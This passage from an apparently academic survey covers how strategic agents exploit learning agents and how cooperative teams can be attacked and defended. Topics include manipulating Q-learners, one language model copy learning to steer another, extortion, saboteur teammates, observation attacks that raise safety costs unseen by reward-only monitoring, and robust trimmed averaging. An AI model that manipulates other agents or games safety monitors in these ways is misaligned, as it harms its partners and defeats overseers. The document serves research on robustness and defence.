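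Learners are safer in zero-sum games, where the leader's value equals the equilibrium payoff. The most a no-regret learner can lose per round then shrinks to zero over time. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, studied a large family of no-regret learners with a constant step size. Small steps make the learner slow to abandon bad actions, while large steps let the strategic player keep it swinging between actions. Even at the best step size, the total loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the total loss and halves the loss per round.

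Fictitious play has no such protection. In matching pennies, two players choose sides of a coin at the same time, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose a fictitious player wants a match and plays heads when its counts are tied. An opponent that alternates between tails and heads, starting with tails, wins every round because it always knows which side the fictitious player will choose. If the opponent played a fixed mix instead, it would win only half the rounds.

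In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) measured how much more a strategic player gains against this form of fictitious play by varying its play than by using the best fixed mix. In 500 random games for each setting, the average gain was substantial in zero-sum games and consistently low in the others. Learners may still be vulnerable in those other games, because the best fixed mix may already exploit them. In Vundurthy and colleagues' game, varying the mix adds nothing to the 14.17 in the long run.

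### Treating Q-learners as a system to control

Q-learning is a more common rule in reinforcement learning. In a repeated game, a Q-learner keeps an estimate $q(b)$ of what each action $b$ pays. After choosing $b$ and receiving payoff $u$, it updates that one estimate:

$$q(b) \leftarrow q(b) + \alpha\,[u - q(b)]$$

The learner chooses action $b$ with probability proportional to $\exp(q(b)/\tau)$, where $q(b)$ is its estimate of the action's value. A smaller $\tau$ makes it favour the action with the highest estimate more strongly. Independent Q-learners treat one another as part of the environment.

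A learner updates its estimate of an action's value only when it tries that action, and a strategic partner can exploit this. Suppose a Q-learner in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, values cooperation at 0.30 and defection at 0.10. Its partner now defects, so the learner gets zero reward for cooperating. With a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.05$, each round lowers its estimate of cooperation by only 5%. After 15 rounds the estimate is still 0.14, and with a temperature of $\tau = 0.01$ the learner still cooperates about 98% of the time. The partner can then cooperate for a while to restore the estimate, and then defect again.

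*Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) turns this idea into a planning problem. The strategic agent knows everyone's payoffs and the Q-learners' step size, starting estimates and $\tau$, and it sees every action. It can therefore track the learners' estimates by running their updates itself, without access to their software.

Those estimates are the state of the problem. Given the estimates and the strategic agent's action, the formula gives the learners' choice probabilities and the possible next estimates, so earlier history makes no difference. With one strategic agent, this is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem in which the environment consists of the other agents' learning. With several, it is a stochastic game, in which the players' actions determine their payoffs and the next state. Arslantas and colleagues solve the case of two strategic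 agents with opposite interests, for which a stable pair of strategies always exists.

The estimates can take any value in a range, so the number of states is infinite. Arslantas and colleagues divide the range of each estimate into 100 intervals, or 20 when there are two Q-learners, and treat all values in an interval as the same. They then find a strategy for this simplified problem using dynamic programming, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

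They prove that the rounding error in the computed values is at most

$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt{|B|}}{\tau(1-\gamma)^3}\,u_{\max},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest total distance between the true estimates and their rounded values, $|B|$ is the number of the learners' joint actions and $u_{\max}$ is the largest payoff in absolute value. The bound guarantees that a fine enough division works, but it says nothing useful about the divisions in the experiments. With payoffs between 0 and 1, two actions, 100 intervals and the experiments' discount factor of 0.8, it allows an error of about 177, although no strategy could earn more than 5. The evidence that the strategies work comes from the simulations.

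In the prisoner's dilemma, planning raised the strategic agent's normalized return to 0.205, from 0.104 as an ordinary Q-learner. Cooperation fell from 95% to 60% because the strategic agent defected while getting the learner to cooperate. In a random zero-sum game with four actions per player, the strategic agent's return rose from 0.447 to 0.534, and the learner's fell.

When a strategic agent and two Q-learners had the same interests, the strategic agent's planning raised each agent's return from 0.159 to 0.240. When its interests were opposed to the learners', planning raised its own return from −0.147 to −0.081 and lowered each learner's from 0.147 to 0.081.

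These results probably understate what a strategic agent could do. A discount factor of 0.8 gives little weight to payoffs more than about ten rounds away, which discourages the agent from giving up early payoffs to shape a learner's habits over many rounds. The rounding may also have lowered the agent's payoff. In a further test with two rivals and a Q-learner, the strategic agent earned 0.500 against a rival that only used Q-learning and 0.509 against one that also planned. An exact planner would earn at least as much against the first rival, which is weaker, as against the second.

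### Steering without full knowledge

In practice, a strategic agent may not know the other agents' payoffs or learning rules. If it has a list of possible rules, and each rule depends only on the agent's last few moves, it can try the best sequence of moves against each rule and keep using the sequence that gives it the highest payoff. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this eventually achieves at least half of the best possible payoff, assuming the strategic agent can reset the learner's memory by repeating an action that gives both sides a payoff of zero.

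A long memory makes a learner harder to probe. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) considers a strategic player that must work out the learner's payoffs from its behaviour. The player can present one mix after another and watch for the best responses, but this takes exponentially longer if the learner weighs its whole history, because it then responds slowly to each new mix. A long memory also has a disadvantage for the learner, since it kept the one in Deng and colleagues' example from switching to Mid.

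Finding the best sequence is hard even with full knowledge. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that approximating the best payoff against fictitious play is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games, so no known method can do it quickly in every large game. This difficulty offers little protection, because a self-interested agent can profit without finding the best sequence.

Several learners can also be harder to lead than one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the strategic player earns less than the leader's value. The player can still secure a weaker version of that value, which accounts for possible correlation between the learners' actions.

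A strategic agent can also learn by trial and error how to steer other learners. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried this with two copies of a small language model. One, the ordinary learner, updated its parameters after every 20-round episode to raise its own reward. The other updated only after five episodes, to raise its total reward across all five. It also saw a running count of past outcomes. It could therefore learn which of its actions changed the ordinary learner's later behaviour, without knowing that learner's update rule or seeing its parameters.

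After training, each pair played 100 more games. The average rewards per round were:

| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Steering agent | Steered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both lose badly if neither does. The stag hunt is the hunters' game described earlier. The steering agent, trained by the same method in each game, exploited the learner in the first three games and helped it in the fourth, where the steering agent could do well only if the learner did too.

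In another run, the researchers gave the steering agent its highest reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The learner's payoffs stayed the same, but it earned 2.86 per round instead of 0.10. Whether susceptibility to steering helped or hurt the learner therefore depended on the steering agent's rewards. The study used one 2-billion-parameter model and two-action games, so the figures don't show how easily larger models could steer one another, or how they would do it in conversation.

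### Agents that adapt within an episode

Weis and colleagues trained sequence-model agents that take the history of the current episode as input, which lets them adapt while their parameters stay fixed. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds per episode. In each round, both agents received a reward of 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, it received 2 and its partner lost 1. Each learning agent played half of its training episodes against another learning agent and half against simple agents that responded only to the previous round, with cooperation probabilities drawn at random. The agents were not told whom they were playing. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other under two training algorithms.

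To find out why, the researchers trained the agents in stages. An agent that trained only against the random partners learned to identify each one during the episode and to play the best response to it. The researchers then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding the partner just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share.

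Suppose an extorter responds so that it always earns three times as much as its partner. A partner that always cooperates gets 0.43 per round, and the extorter gets 1.29. The partner would get 0 by always defecting, so an agent that adapts to raise its own payoff learns to cooperate.

The trained extorters earned about 0.9 per round with one algorithm and 1.25 with the other. Under these payoffs, when an extorter gets 1.25, its partner can get at most 0.5, half of what each agent would get from mutual cooperation. The extorter that got 0.9 took the larger share but earned slightly less than it would have under mutual cooperation.

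In the next stage, two extorters trained against each other. If each insists on three times the other's payoff, both can be satisfied only if each gets 0. But each extorter also adapts during the episode and rewards the other for cooperating more, so both became more cooperative within episodes, and their parameter updates reinforced the change. They reached stable cooperation with one algorithm, but with the other, some pairs fell back into mutual defection after first moving towards cooperation, because the training was unstable.

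Cooperation also depended on how the agents had trained. When the researchers left out the random partners, the learning agents ended in mutual defection, because they had no reason to learn to adapt. The same happened when the researchers told each agent at the start of an episode which kind of partner it faced. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to learn from the partner's moves, so the partner can't influence it through them. An operator who labels every agent to make a system safer could therefore remove the pressure to cooperate.

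Whether being open to influence harms an agent depends first on whether it can influence the other agents in return. A deployed team that adapts in context but has fixed parameters is in the same position as the frozen agent in the extortion experiment. Other agents can exploit its adaptation, and it can't learn to push back without further training. The frozen-team test described earlier can reveal this weakness, even in a team whose members cooperate perfectly with each other.

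The exploited agent also needs a way to lower the exploiter's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, either player can do this by defecting. In the irrigation example, A's valve opens first and nothing B does affects A's supply, so B can't give A a reason to go back to drawing two units, however well it adapts.

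## Tests and training with deliberately harmful teammates

An operator often can't tell in advance what another owner will want. One owner may want more deliveries and another a longer battery life, and a test built around one goal can miss the damage that pursuing the other would cause. Many researchers therefore test the team against a member trained to minimise the team's return. Some then train the team with this hostile member, hoping that the team will learn to cope with anything milder.

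### How pessimistic the estimate is

A perfect saboteur would do at least as much harm as a self-interested member, but testers can only use the saboteur that their training finds. In the irrigation example, B loses 60 to a perfect saboteur and 30 to a self-interested A. If the tester's training gets stuck on a policy that draws from one to four units at random, B loses 22.5 on average, and the tester would report a "worst case" less harmful than self-interest.

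### Taking over one member of a team

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran early tests of this kind, now mainly of historical interest. Five units in StarCraft II had learned to beat an equal force run by the game. The researchers took over one unit's actions for 500 games per method, while the other four kept their trained policies:

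| How the unit chooses its actions | Team's average reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest value by its own estimate | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Trained to minimize the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

When the unit acted randomly, reward fell 84% as much as it did with the trained saboteur. Much of the saboteur's damage therefore probably came from the team losing one of its five fighters. The results don't include a run without that unit, which would have shown how much.

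The unit that chose its lowest-valued actions walked out of the enemy's sight, stayed there, and survived its team's defeat. The trained saboteur also hid until its team was nearly beaten, then approached the enemy to die. All five units share the team's reward, so a unit that maximized this reward would fight. But if its owner cared about the unit's survival instead, hiding would be the sensible choice, and the team would win about one game in a hundred, so the worst-case estimate would hardly be pessimistic.

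Lin and colleagues then attacked the unit through its observations, without changing its software. Their attacker used a trained policy to pick a damaging action, then adjusted the 96 numbers the unit receives as input until its network selected that action. This reduced the team's reward by 10.62, almost exactly as much as direct control did. The attack had to target particular actions, because the team still won 28.7% of its games when a cruder version only pushed the network away from the action it would normally select.

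This attack requires the unit's network parameters, but the later attacks in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* use only observations. In six of ten foraging tasks, they did at least as well as an attack that assumes more knowledge. Returns fell fastest in the tasks that demanded the most cooperation. These results apply mostly to intruders, since an owner who already controls a machine has no reason to deceive its sensors.

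### Luring teammates by moving

A hostile member can also mislead the others through its visible actions. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that controls one member and has no access to the others' networks. The attacker can use the full state of the environment while training in a simulator, but only its own observations once deployed.

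The attacker first learns to predict how its teammates will act next. It then earns a bonus for influencing them. A natural measure of influence is mutual information, which compares how uncertain a teammate's next action is with and without knowledge of the attacker's action:

$$I = H(a_{\text{teammate}}) - H(a_{\text{teammate}} \mid a_{\text{attacker}})$$

Here $H$ stands for uncertainty, given the current state and the teammates' current actions. The attacker can raise the mutual information without influencing anyone, by choosing actions that match what its teammates were already about to do. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the second term. They also added a second learner that identifies the action by each teammate that would hurt the team most in the long run, and the attacker gets its bonus for pushing teammates towards those actions. When they used ordinary mutual information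 instead, the attack often did worse than with no bonus.

The full method gave the strongest attack in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, which comprised six StarCraft battles and six robot-control problems. In a battle of ten units against eleven, the attacker's movements split its team into groups that reached the enemy at different times, and the units spread their fire instead of focusing it. The simulated results are learning curves of the attacker's reward, which make it hard to work out how much the team's performance fell.

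The researchers also tried the attack on ten small physical robots that had learned to gather in one place, running each method ten times. Under four older attacks, the other robots gathered as usual while the attacker drove away. The new attacker lured one robot into joining it instead of the group. Someone testing with only the older methods could have concluded that one harmful robot can't disrupt the rest.

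A self-interested robot that shared the others' reward for gathering would have no reason to keep them apart. But if its owner wanted to save its battery, it could gain by staying put and drawing the others to it. The experiment shows that a robot can influence where another goes just by moving, and a selfish owner could use that ability for a different purpose.

### Extra teammates that get in the way

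*CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) added one, two or three hostile units, called "traitors", to a StarCraft team instead of taking over existing units. The team's six or eight original units had learned to fight an equal number of enemies, and the six-unit team won nearly every game before the traitors joined. The traitors couldn't attack their allies but could bump into them, so they did harm through their actions. They had access to the team's reward but didn't need access to its networks.

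This design separates the effect of sabotage from the effect of lost help. The team had learned to win without the extra units, so a fall in its win rate comes from their presence.

Traitors that trained simply to minimize the team's reward mostly ran away. Chen and colleagues gave others a curiosity bonus for leading the team into unfamiliar positions. If $N(s)$ measures how unfamiliar state $s$ is, the bonus for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

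$$\gamma N(s_{t+1}) - N(s_t).$$

Over a whole episode the terms cancel, leaving only $-N(s_0)$, which the traitors can't affect. The bonus therefore guides exploration without changing which policy is best. With it, the traitors learned to collide with their allies at the start and then move back and forth at the edge of the allies' sight. The team's win rate fell further, especially with two or more traitors. Both kinds of traitor had the same goal and powers, so the difference between them is entirely due to the simpler search failing to find the better policy.

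A self-interested unit that valued its survival would probably run away too. This would do little harm here, because the team had never relied on the extra unit. By contrast, Lin and colleagues' team of five lost almost every game because one of its units hid. A selfish unit has no reason to collide with its allies on purpose, but it might still get in their way in a task where both want the same space, such as a warehouse aisle.

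### Attacks on safety limits

Return can be the wrong measure if a team also has to stay within safety limits. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied teams that had learned to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. The attacks used full access to the team's policies and critics to slightly alter some agents' observations. The strongest attacks also took into account how the unaffected agents would compensate.

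In one task, six agents manipulate an object with simulated robotic hands. These are the average safety costs per episode for four training methods when an attack affects three of the six agents:

| Training method | No attack | Random noise | Attack aimed at higher reward | Attack aimed at higher safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 117.9 | 129.8 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
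| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 15.8 | 26.3 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.4 |

The teams in the first two rows have a reliability problem, since random noise did about as much harm as a targeted attack. The teams in the last two rows barely reacted to noise, and a tester who simulated only faulty sensors would have judged the MAPPO-Lag team perfectly safe. The costs vary widely between episodes, so small differences in the table mean little.

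The attack aimed at higher reward is the closest to self-interest. It raised the task reward of all four teams by 3% to 6% and also raised their safety cost. Safety limits often rule out profitable behaviour, so an agent that ignores them can earn more. An owner paid by output has this motive and could retrain its agent without the safety cost, with no need to tamper with observations. An operator who monitored only the task reward would see nothing wrong, so the study recommends also checking the observed safety cost against the predicted one.

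The study proves an upper limit on how much an attack on a single step can add to the safety cost. The limit grows with the square of the number of affected agents, so it is nine times as high for three agents as for one. The measured increase over whole episodes was much less steep, so the limit is useful as an upper bound but would predict the actual increase poorly. For the MACPO team, the attack aimed at safety cost added about 40 with one affected agent, 60 with two and 64 with three.

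### Robustness to one disturbance rarely brings another

None of these four experiments used messages, and each tested only a few disturbances. In a much broader 2025 study, Li and colleagues trained teams for 18 tasks that involved controlling robot hands, drones, traffic signals or power-grid voltage. They compared 34 training configurations with five random seeds each and evaluated every trained team under 27 conditions, for a total of 82,620 evaluations.

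The study includes 13 disturbances. Six alter observations and six alter actions, using random noise, a short-sighted attack or a trained attacker, each applied either weakly to all agents or more strongly to one. The thirteenth changes physical properties of the environment, such as mass. For each disturbance, Li and colleagues measured robustness, which is the return while the disturbance continues, and resilience, which is the return when the team starts from the disturbed state with no further disturbance.

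Teams that cooperated well in normal conditions also tended to cope with mild disturbances. This correlation weakened as the disturbances became more damaging, so good performance in normal conditions is little evidence of robustness to severe attacks. Robustness to altered actions didn't predict robustness to altered observations or a changed environment.

The earlier paper *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) seems to conflict with this. It reported that teams trained against a worst-case teammate, using a method called EIR-MAPPO, also withstood altered observations they had never met in training. Li and colleagues cite the same method as an example of robustness that did not carry over. The 2023 tests used a toy problem, a foraging game and StarCraft, so a favourable result there may not hold in a power grid. Testers should check each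 kind of disturbance separately.

Training settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Giving the critic a higher learning rate than the actor helped, as did Leaky ReLU, a network component that always passes on some signal. Two standard techniques, GAE (which smooths the learning signal over several steps) and PopArt (which rescales the critic's targets), hurt on average. Sharing one policy among all agents also hurt on average, though it helped when the agents were alike. MADDPG was more robust than MAPPO and HAPPO to altered actions, but less robust to altered observations.

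With the best settings for each task, normal performance rose by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the settings using the same kinds of scores they report. The same caution applies to their advice to stop training early, because their rule keeps the version of the team with the best combined score, and that version can hardly do worse than the final one.

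The study also gives limited evidence about a self-interested member. In its tests of altered actions by one agent, the hostile policy has a weight of 0.2 and the agent's normal policy has a weight of 0.8. An owner who replaces a machine's policy replaces all of it, so a team could pass these tests and still fail against an agent that never cooperates.

### Why practice with a saboteur teaches so little

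In a zero-sum game such as Go, an agent can improve by playing against copies of itself, because each copy gains by exploiting the other's weaknesses. In a cooperative task, the copies have nothing to gain from each other's mistakes, and both learn to avoid situations that their partner handles badly. The weaknesses therefore remain and appear only when the agent is paired with a different partner.

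An obvious remedy is to train with a partner that minimizes the team's return. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, explain why this fails. In an example modelled on one of theirs, two robots meet in a corridor and receive the same reward:

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right | Partner rams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
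| Robot keeps right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A return-minimizing partner always rams the robot. The robot gets −1 whatever it does, so it can't learn anything from this partner. Lauffer and colleagues call the partner's behaviour self-sabotage because ramming also lowers the partner's own reward.

Training of this kind can produce saboteurs. In one experiment, researchers hoped to produce a variety of strategies by using an existing method that trains agents to do well with their own partners and badly with others. The agents played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together, and scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. With an unfamiliar partner, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish, rather than cooking in a different way.

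### Adversaries that have to be rational

Lauffer and colleagues' solution is to allow only adversaries that would be good teammates for somebody. Let $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ be the set of best responses to $\pi'$, the policies that earn an agent the most when its teammates follow $\pi'$. With $J_C(\pi_C, d)$ again standing for the cooperative agents' average return when the remaining member follows policy $d$, a rational adversary solves

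$$\min_d J_C(\pi_C, d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some possible } \pi'.$$

In the corridor, ramming is never a best response, but keeping right is the best response to a robot that keeps right. If the trained robot always keeps left, a rational adversary keeps right and the robot gets 0. The robot can learn to do better against this adversary by randomizing. If it keeps left with probability $p$, it gets $p$ against a partner on the left and $1-p$ against a partner on the right. The highest payoff it can guarantee is 0.5, at $p = 0.5$.

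This rule also gives a tighter estimate of the harm from self-interest. A self-interested agent plays a best response to its actual team, so the rule always allows its policy. The worst rational adversary therefore does at least as much harm as a self-interested agent, but no more than an unrestricted saboteur. In the irrigation example, drawing three units is A's best choice whatever B does, so a rational adversary must draw three, and the estimated loss equals the loss from self-interest.

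Training an agent directly under this rule is hard, so rational policy gradient gives each adversary a separate practice partner, the manipulator. The adversary learns only to earn as much as it can with the manipulator. The manipulator plays so that the adversary learns habits that work badly with the agent under test. It calculates how a small change in its own play would alter the adversary's next learning step, and how that step would alter the tested agent's return. A strategic agent can use the same kind of steering against a learner. The adversary also practises a little with the tested agent, so that it doesn't fail just because that agent is unfamiliar. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

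In Overcooked, the method found a rational adversary that cut a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6. The agent had always moved clockwise around its partner, and the adversary moved counterclockwise, so they blocked each other. The score shows how brittle the agent was, but even this rational worst case greatly overstates the harm from self-interest here, because a self-interested cook who shared the reward for meals would learn to move clockwise.

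When Lauffer and colleagues applied the rationality rule to the method that had produced the saboteurs, the agents scored 240 both with their own partners and with others.

Another test used a game in which two agents who can't see each other earn more by collecting coins of the same colour. The researchers pitted trained agents against three kinds of adversary. One rational adversary minimized the agent's reward, and another maximized the agent's regret, which is the gap between its reward and what a different agent would earn with the same adversary. The third was an unrestricted saboteur.

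| How the agent trained | Reward at end of training | Rational adversary | Regret-maximizing rational adversary | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Against a return-minimizer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a rational return-minimizer | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Against a rational regret-maximizer | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0 |

Ordinary adversarial training produced an agent that couldn't play at all, while both rational versions produced robust agents. The self-play agent seemed robust against the first rational adversary but lost most of its reward against the second, so finding a strong enough attack remains a problem even with rational adversaries. Searching for regret is useful because it finds weaknesses that another policy has already avoided.

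Every agent scored 0 against the saboteur, which collected no coins. If a task needs two participants, training one can't make up for the other not taking part. The games were also small, and the results don't show how well the method would work in a large team with private rewards.

### When caution destroys cooperation

The robot that keeps left half the time is safe with any rational partner, but with a partner that always keeps left, it earns 0.5 when it could have earned 1. A robot that can see which way its partner is heading avoids most of this loss, but many agents have to choose before they know what the others will do.

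Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues study this problem in a stag hunt in *The Price of Paranoia* (2026). Two hunters each get 5 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after it alone gets −5, and one who hunts hares gets 2 whatever the other does. If the partner hunts the stag with probability $q$, hunting it too yields $5q - 5(1-q) = 10q - 5$ on average. This is at least as good as the 2 from hunting hares only if the partner hunts the stag at least 70% of the time ($q \ge 0.7$).

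A risk-averse hunter subtracts something for uncertainty. One common rule subtracts $\beta$ standard deviations from the average, so the hunter joins in only if

$$10q - 5 - 10\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)} \ge 2.$$

The partner has to be reliable about 87% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and about 94% of the time with $\beta = 1$. A hunter that plans for the worst case joins the hunt only if it is certain of its partner. Ganguly and colleagues prove that this kind of caution always raises the threshold.

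The harm from caution depends on how reliable real partners are. If the partner is reliable 60% of the time, both a neutral hunter and a cautious one hunt hares, so caution makes no difference. At 95%, both hunt the stag. Between 70% and 87%, a cautious hunter with $\beta = 0.5$ hunts hares even though hunting the stag would give it a higher average payoff. At 80%, it gives up an average of 1 per round. Its partner does much worse, getting −5 whenever it goes after the stag alone. A saboteur in this game would also hunt hares, so the partner can't distinguish it from the cautious hunter.

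Good partners are most likely to fall in this range while they are still learning, because they sometimes try other actions. If two cautious hunters learn together, each becomes less willing to join in when the other retreats, and both can end up hunting hares for a reward of 2 when they could have had 5.

Training against a harmful teammate has the same effect. The worst partner hunts hares, so the trained agent learns to hunt hares with everyone. The rationality rule doesn't prevent this, because hunting hares is the best response to another hare hunter. Mixing harmful partners with ones that always hunt the stag does help. If the agent can't tell them apart, hunting the stag remains its best choice as long as less than 30% of the mixture is harmful. A merely selfish partner is no threat to an agent that reliably hunts the stag, because the partner earns 5 by joining in and 2 by staying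 away. An agent that always hunts hares would be protected from malicious partners but would lose the chance to cooperate with selfish ones.

Ganguly and colleagues propose applying the caution to learning instead of to rewards. Their agent keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often its partner cooperates and multiplies each update from a stag hunt by

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 + \beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

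With $\beta = 1$ and a partner that cooperates half the time, updates shrink to 80% of their usual size, so a few chance failures are less likely to drive the agent away. In one experiment this setting led to stable cooperation, while an ordinary learner chose the stag only about 63% of the time. But the paper describes $\beta = 1$ as risk-seeking in that experiment and as risk-averse in another, where cooperation fell to about 50% when the partner was very noisy. The experiments therefore don't establish that the remedy works. The remedy could also help an exploiter, because it slows the agent's response to a partner that really has stopped cooperating.

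## Filtering what agents share, and what filtering cannot do

Training with harmful teammates makes an agent act more cautiously. If a team learns by averaging estimates, its agents can also be selective about which estimates they accept. If they accept every estimate, one agent that never averages its own with the others' can set the whole team's goal. The usual defence is to discard the most extreme estimates before averaging.

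### Trimmed averaging

The designer first chooses $H$, the largest number of deviating agents that any agent should expect among its neighbours. In each round, an agent discards the $H$ highest of the received values above its own and the $H$ lowest of those below. If either side has fewer than $H$ values, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the rest with its own value. With $H=0$, this rule is ordinary averaging. Control theorists call the rule W-MSR, and *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) notes that its main advantage is that agents need only local information.

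Suppose four honest agents hold 2, 4, 6 and 8, a fifth agent sends 100, everyone hears everyone else, and $H=1$:

| Agent's own value | Values it discards | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | (2 + 4 + 6 + 8) / 4 = 5 |
| 4 | 2 and 100 | (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6 |
| 6 | 2 and 100 | (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6 |
| 8 | 2 and 100 | (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6 |

With ordinary averaging, all four would have moved to 24 after one round and towards 100 over time. With trimming, they settle at 6, which is still above the honest average of 5 even though no agent used the 100. This happens because the agents discarded the 100 instead of the 8, but still discarded the 2. Without the fifth agent, they would have discarded both the 8 and the 2 and settled at 5.

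An error of this size can change what the team does. Suppose the four honest agents would get rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8 from plan P, and 5.5 each from plan Q. They should choose Q. But the fifth agent can push their estimate for P up to 6, and it can't move their estimate for Q because the honest agents all have the same value for that plan. They then choose P and lose an average of 0.5 each.

The fifth agent can also send a value that the others keep. If it sends 7, all four honest agents include it in their averages, because each has a more extreme value to discard. They have no reason to reject it, since an honest agent could have held 7. The fifth agent could move the others to about 6.2 by matching the highest honest value in every round (8, then 6.5, then 6.25).

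But it can't push them above 8. Suppose an agent with at most $H$ deviating neighbours keeps a deviating value that is above its own. It must have discarded $H$ values at least as high, and at most $H-1$ of those came from other deviating neighbours. So at least one honest neighbour holds a value at least as high as the one the agent kept. The same argument applies to low values, so deviating agents can only move the honest agents' values within the range those values already span.

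Trimming can pull the result away from the average even if nobody deviates. If a system has only four agents, all honest, and they hold 2, 4, 6 and 20, they settle at 5 with $H=1$, although their average is 8. The agent with 20 may have a real stake in the decision, but the others discard its value as they would an attacker's.

### How connected the network must be

In a sparse network, trimming can stop honest agents from ever agreeing. Suppose eight agents are split into two groups of four, and each agent hears the other three in its group and one agent in the other group. Everyone in the first group holds 0 and everyone in the second holds 10. With $H=1$, each agent discards the only value it receives from the other group, so no agent changes its value. This happens even though no agent deviates and the network would stay connected if any three agents failed. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic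 Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience* (2022) uses an example of this kind to explain why ordinary connectivity is the wrong measure.

The right measure of a network here is its robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member that hears from $r$ or more agents outside its group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) reports that trimmed averaging leads the honest agents to agreement if the network is $(2H+1)$-robust. Some new information then always gets through the trimming. According to the survey, trimmed averaging fails on some $2H$-robust networks. The requirement is somewhat weaker if there are at most $H$ deviating agents in total and each must send the same message to all its neighbours, as with a radio broadcast.

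These conditions limit how many deviating agents a team can tolerate. According to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), no network of $n$ agents is more than $\lceil n/2\rceil$-robust, even if every agent hears every other agent. A team therefore needs at least five agents to meet the condition for $H=1$, nine for $H=2$ and 13 for $H=3$. Checking whether a given network is robust enough is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network.

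An operator who designs the network can avoid the check. Lee and Panagou prove that a network is $r$-robust if $r$ hub agents are linked to every other agent and the team has at least $2r-1$ members. Three hubs are therefore enough for $H=1$ in any team of five or more.

### Reducing each message to one number

The examples so far involve a single number, but a critic has many parameters. Trimming each parameter separately leaves room for manipulation. Suppose half the honest agents hold the parameters (0, 3), the other half hold (3, 0), and the estimate in some state is the sum of the two. Every honest agent estimates 3. A message of (3, 3) looks normal when each parameter is checked separately, but it gives an estimate of 6.

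In their follow-up on defences, Figura and colleagues show that such errors can build up during learning. In their example, three cooperative agents estimate the team's reward in two equally common states. Their rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1. The model's first parameter is the estimate for state 0, and the sum of its two parameters is the estimate for state 1. The correct parameters are 2 and −4. A fourth agent always sends 5 and −10, and the others trim each parameter separately.

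The cooperative agents end up with an estimate above 3 for state 0, higher than any of their actual rewards. The attacker pulls the first parameter up and the second down. The low second parameter makes the estimate for state 1 too low. When the agents learn from their rewards in state 1, they raise both parameters to correct that estimate, which pushes the estimate for state 0 even higher.

Some methods avoid such errors by treating all the parameters together, but they need far more honest agents. Figura and colleagues cite a result that, for machines to agree exactly on a list of numbers, the count of reliable machines must be proportional to the count of unreliable ones times the length of the list. Agreeing on a critic with a thousand parameters would therefore take thousands of agents.

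Their solution relies on the agents using the same features. When an honest agent learns from one step, it moves its parameters along the current feature vector $f$, by a distance that depends on its estimation error. The error is therefore the only new information in its message. Agent $i$ can recover an approximation of it from the parameters $\tilde\lambda^j$ that agent $j$ sends:

$$\epsilon^{ij} = \frac{f^\top(\tilde\lambda^j - \lambda^i)}{\alpha_t\,\|f\|^2}$$

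This calculation is a projection. It ignores every part of the message that doesn't lie along $f$, and it is exact once the agents agree on their parameters. Agent $i$ then trims and averages these single numbers and applies the result, $\epsilon^i$, to its own parameters:

$$\lambda^i \leftarrow \lambda^i + \alpha_t\,\epsilon^i f$$

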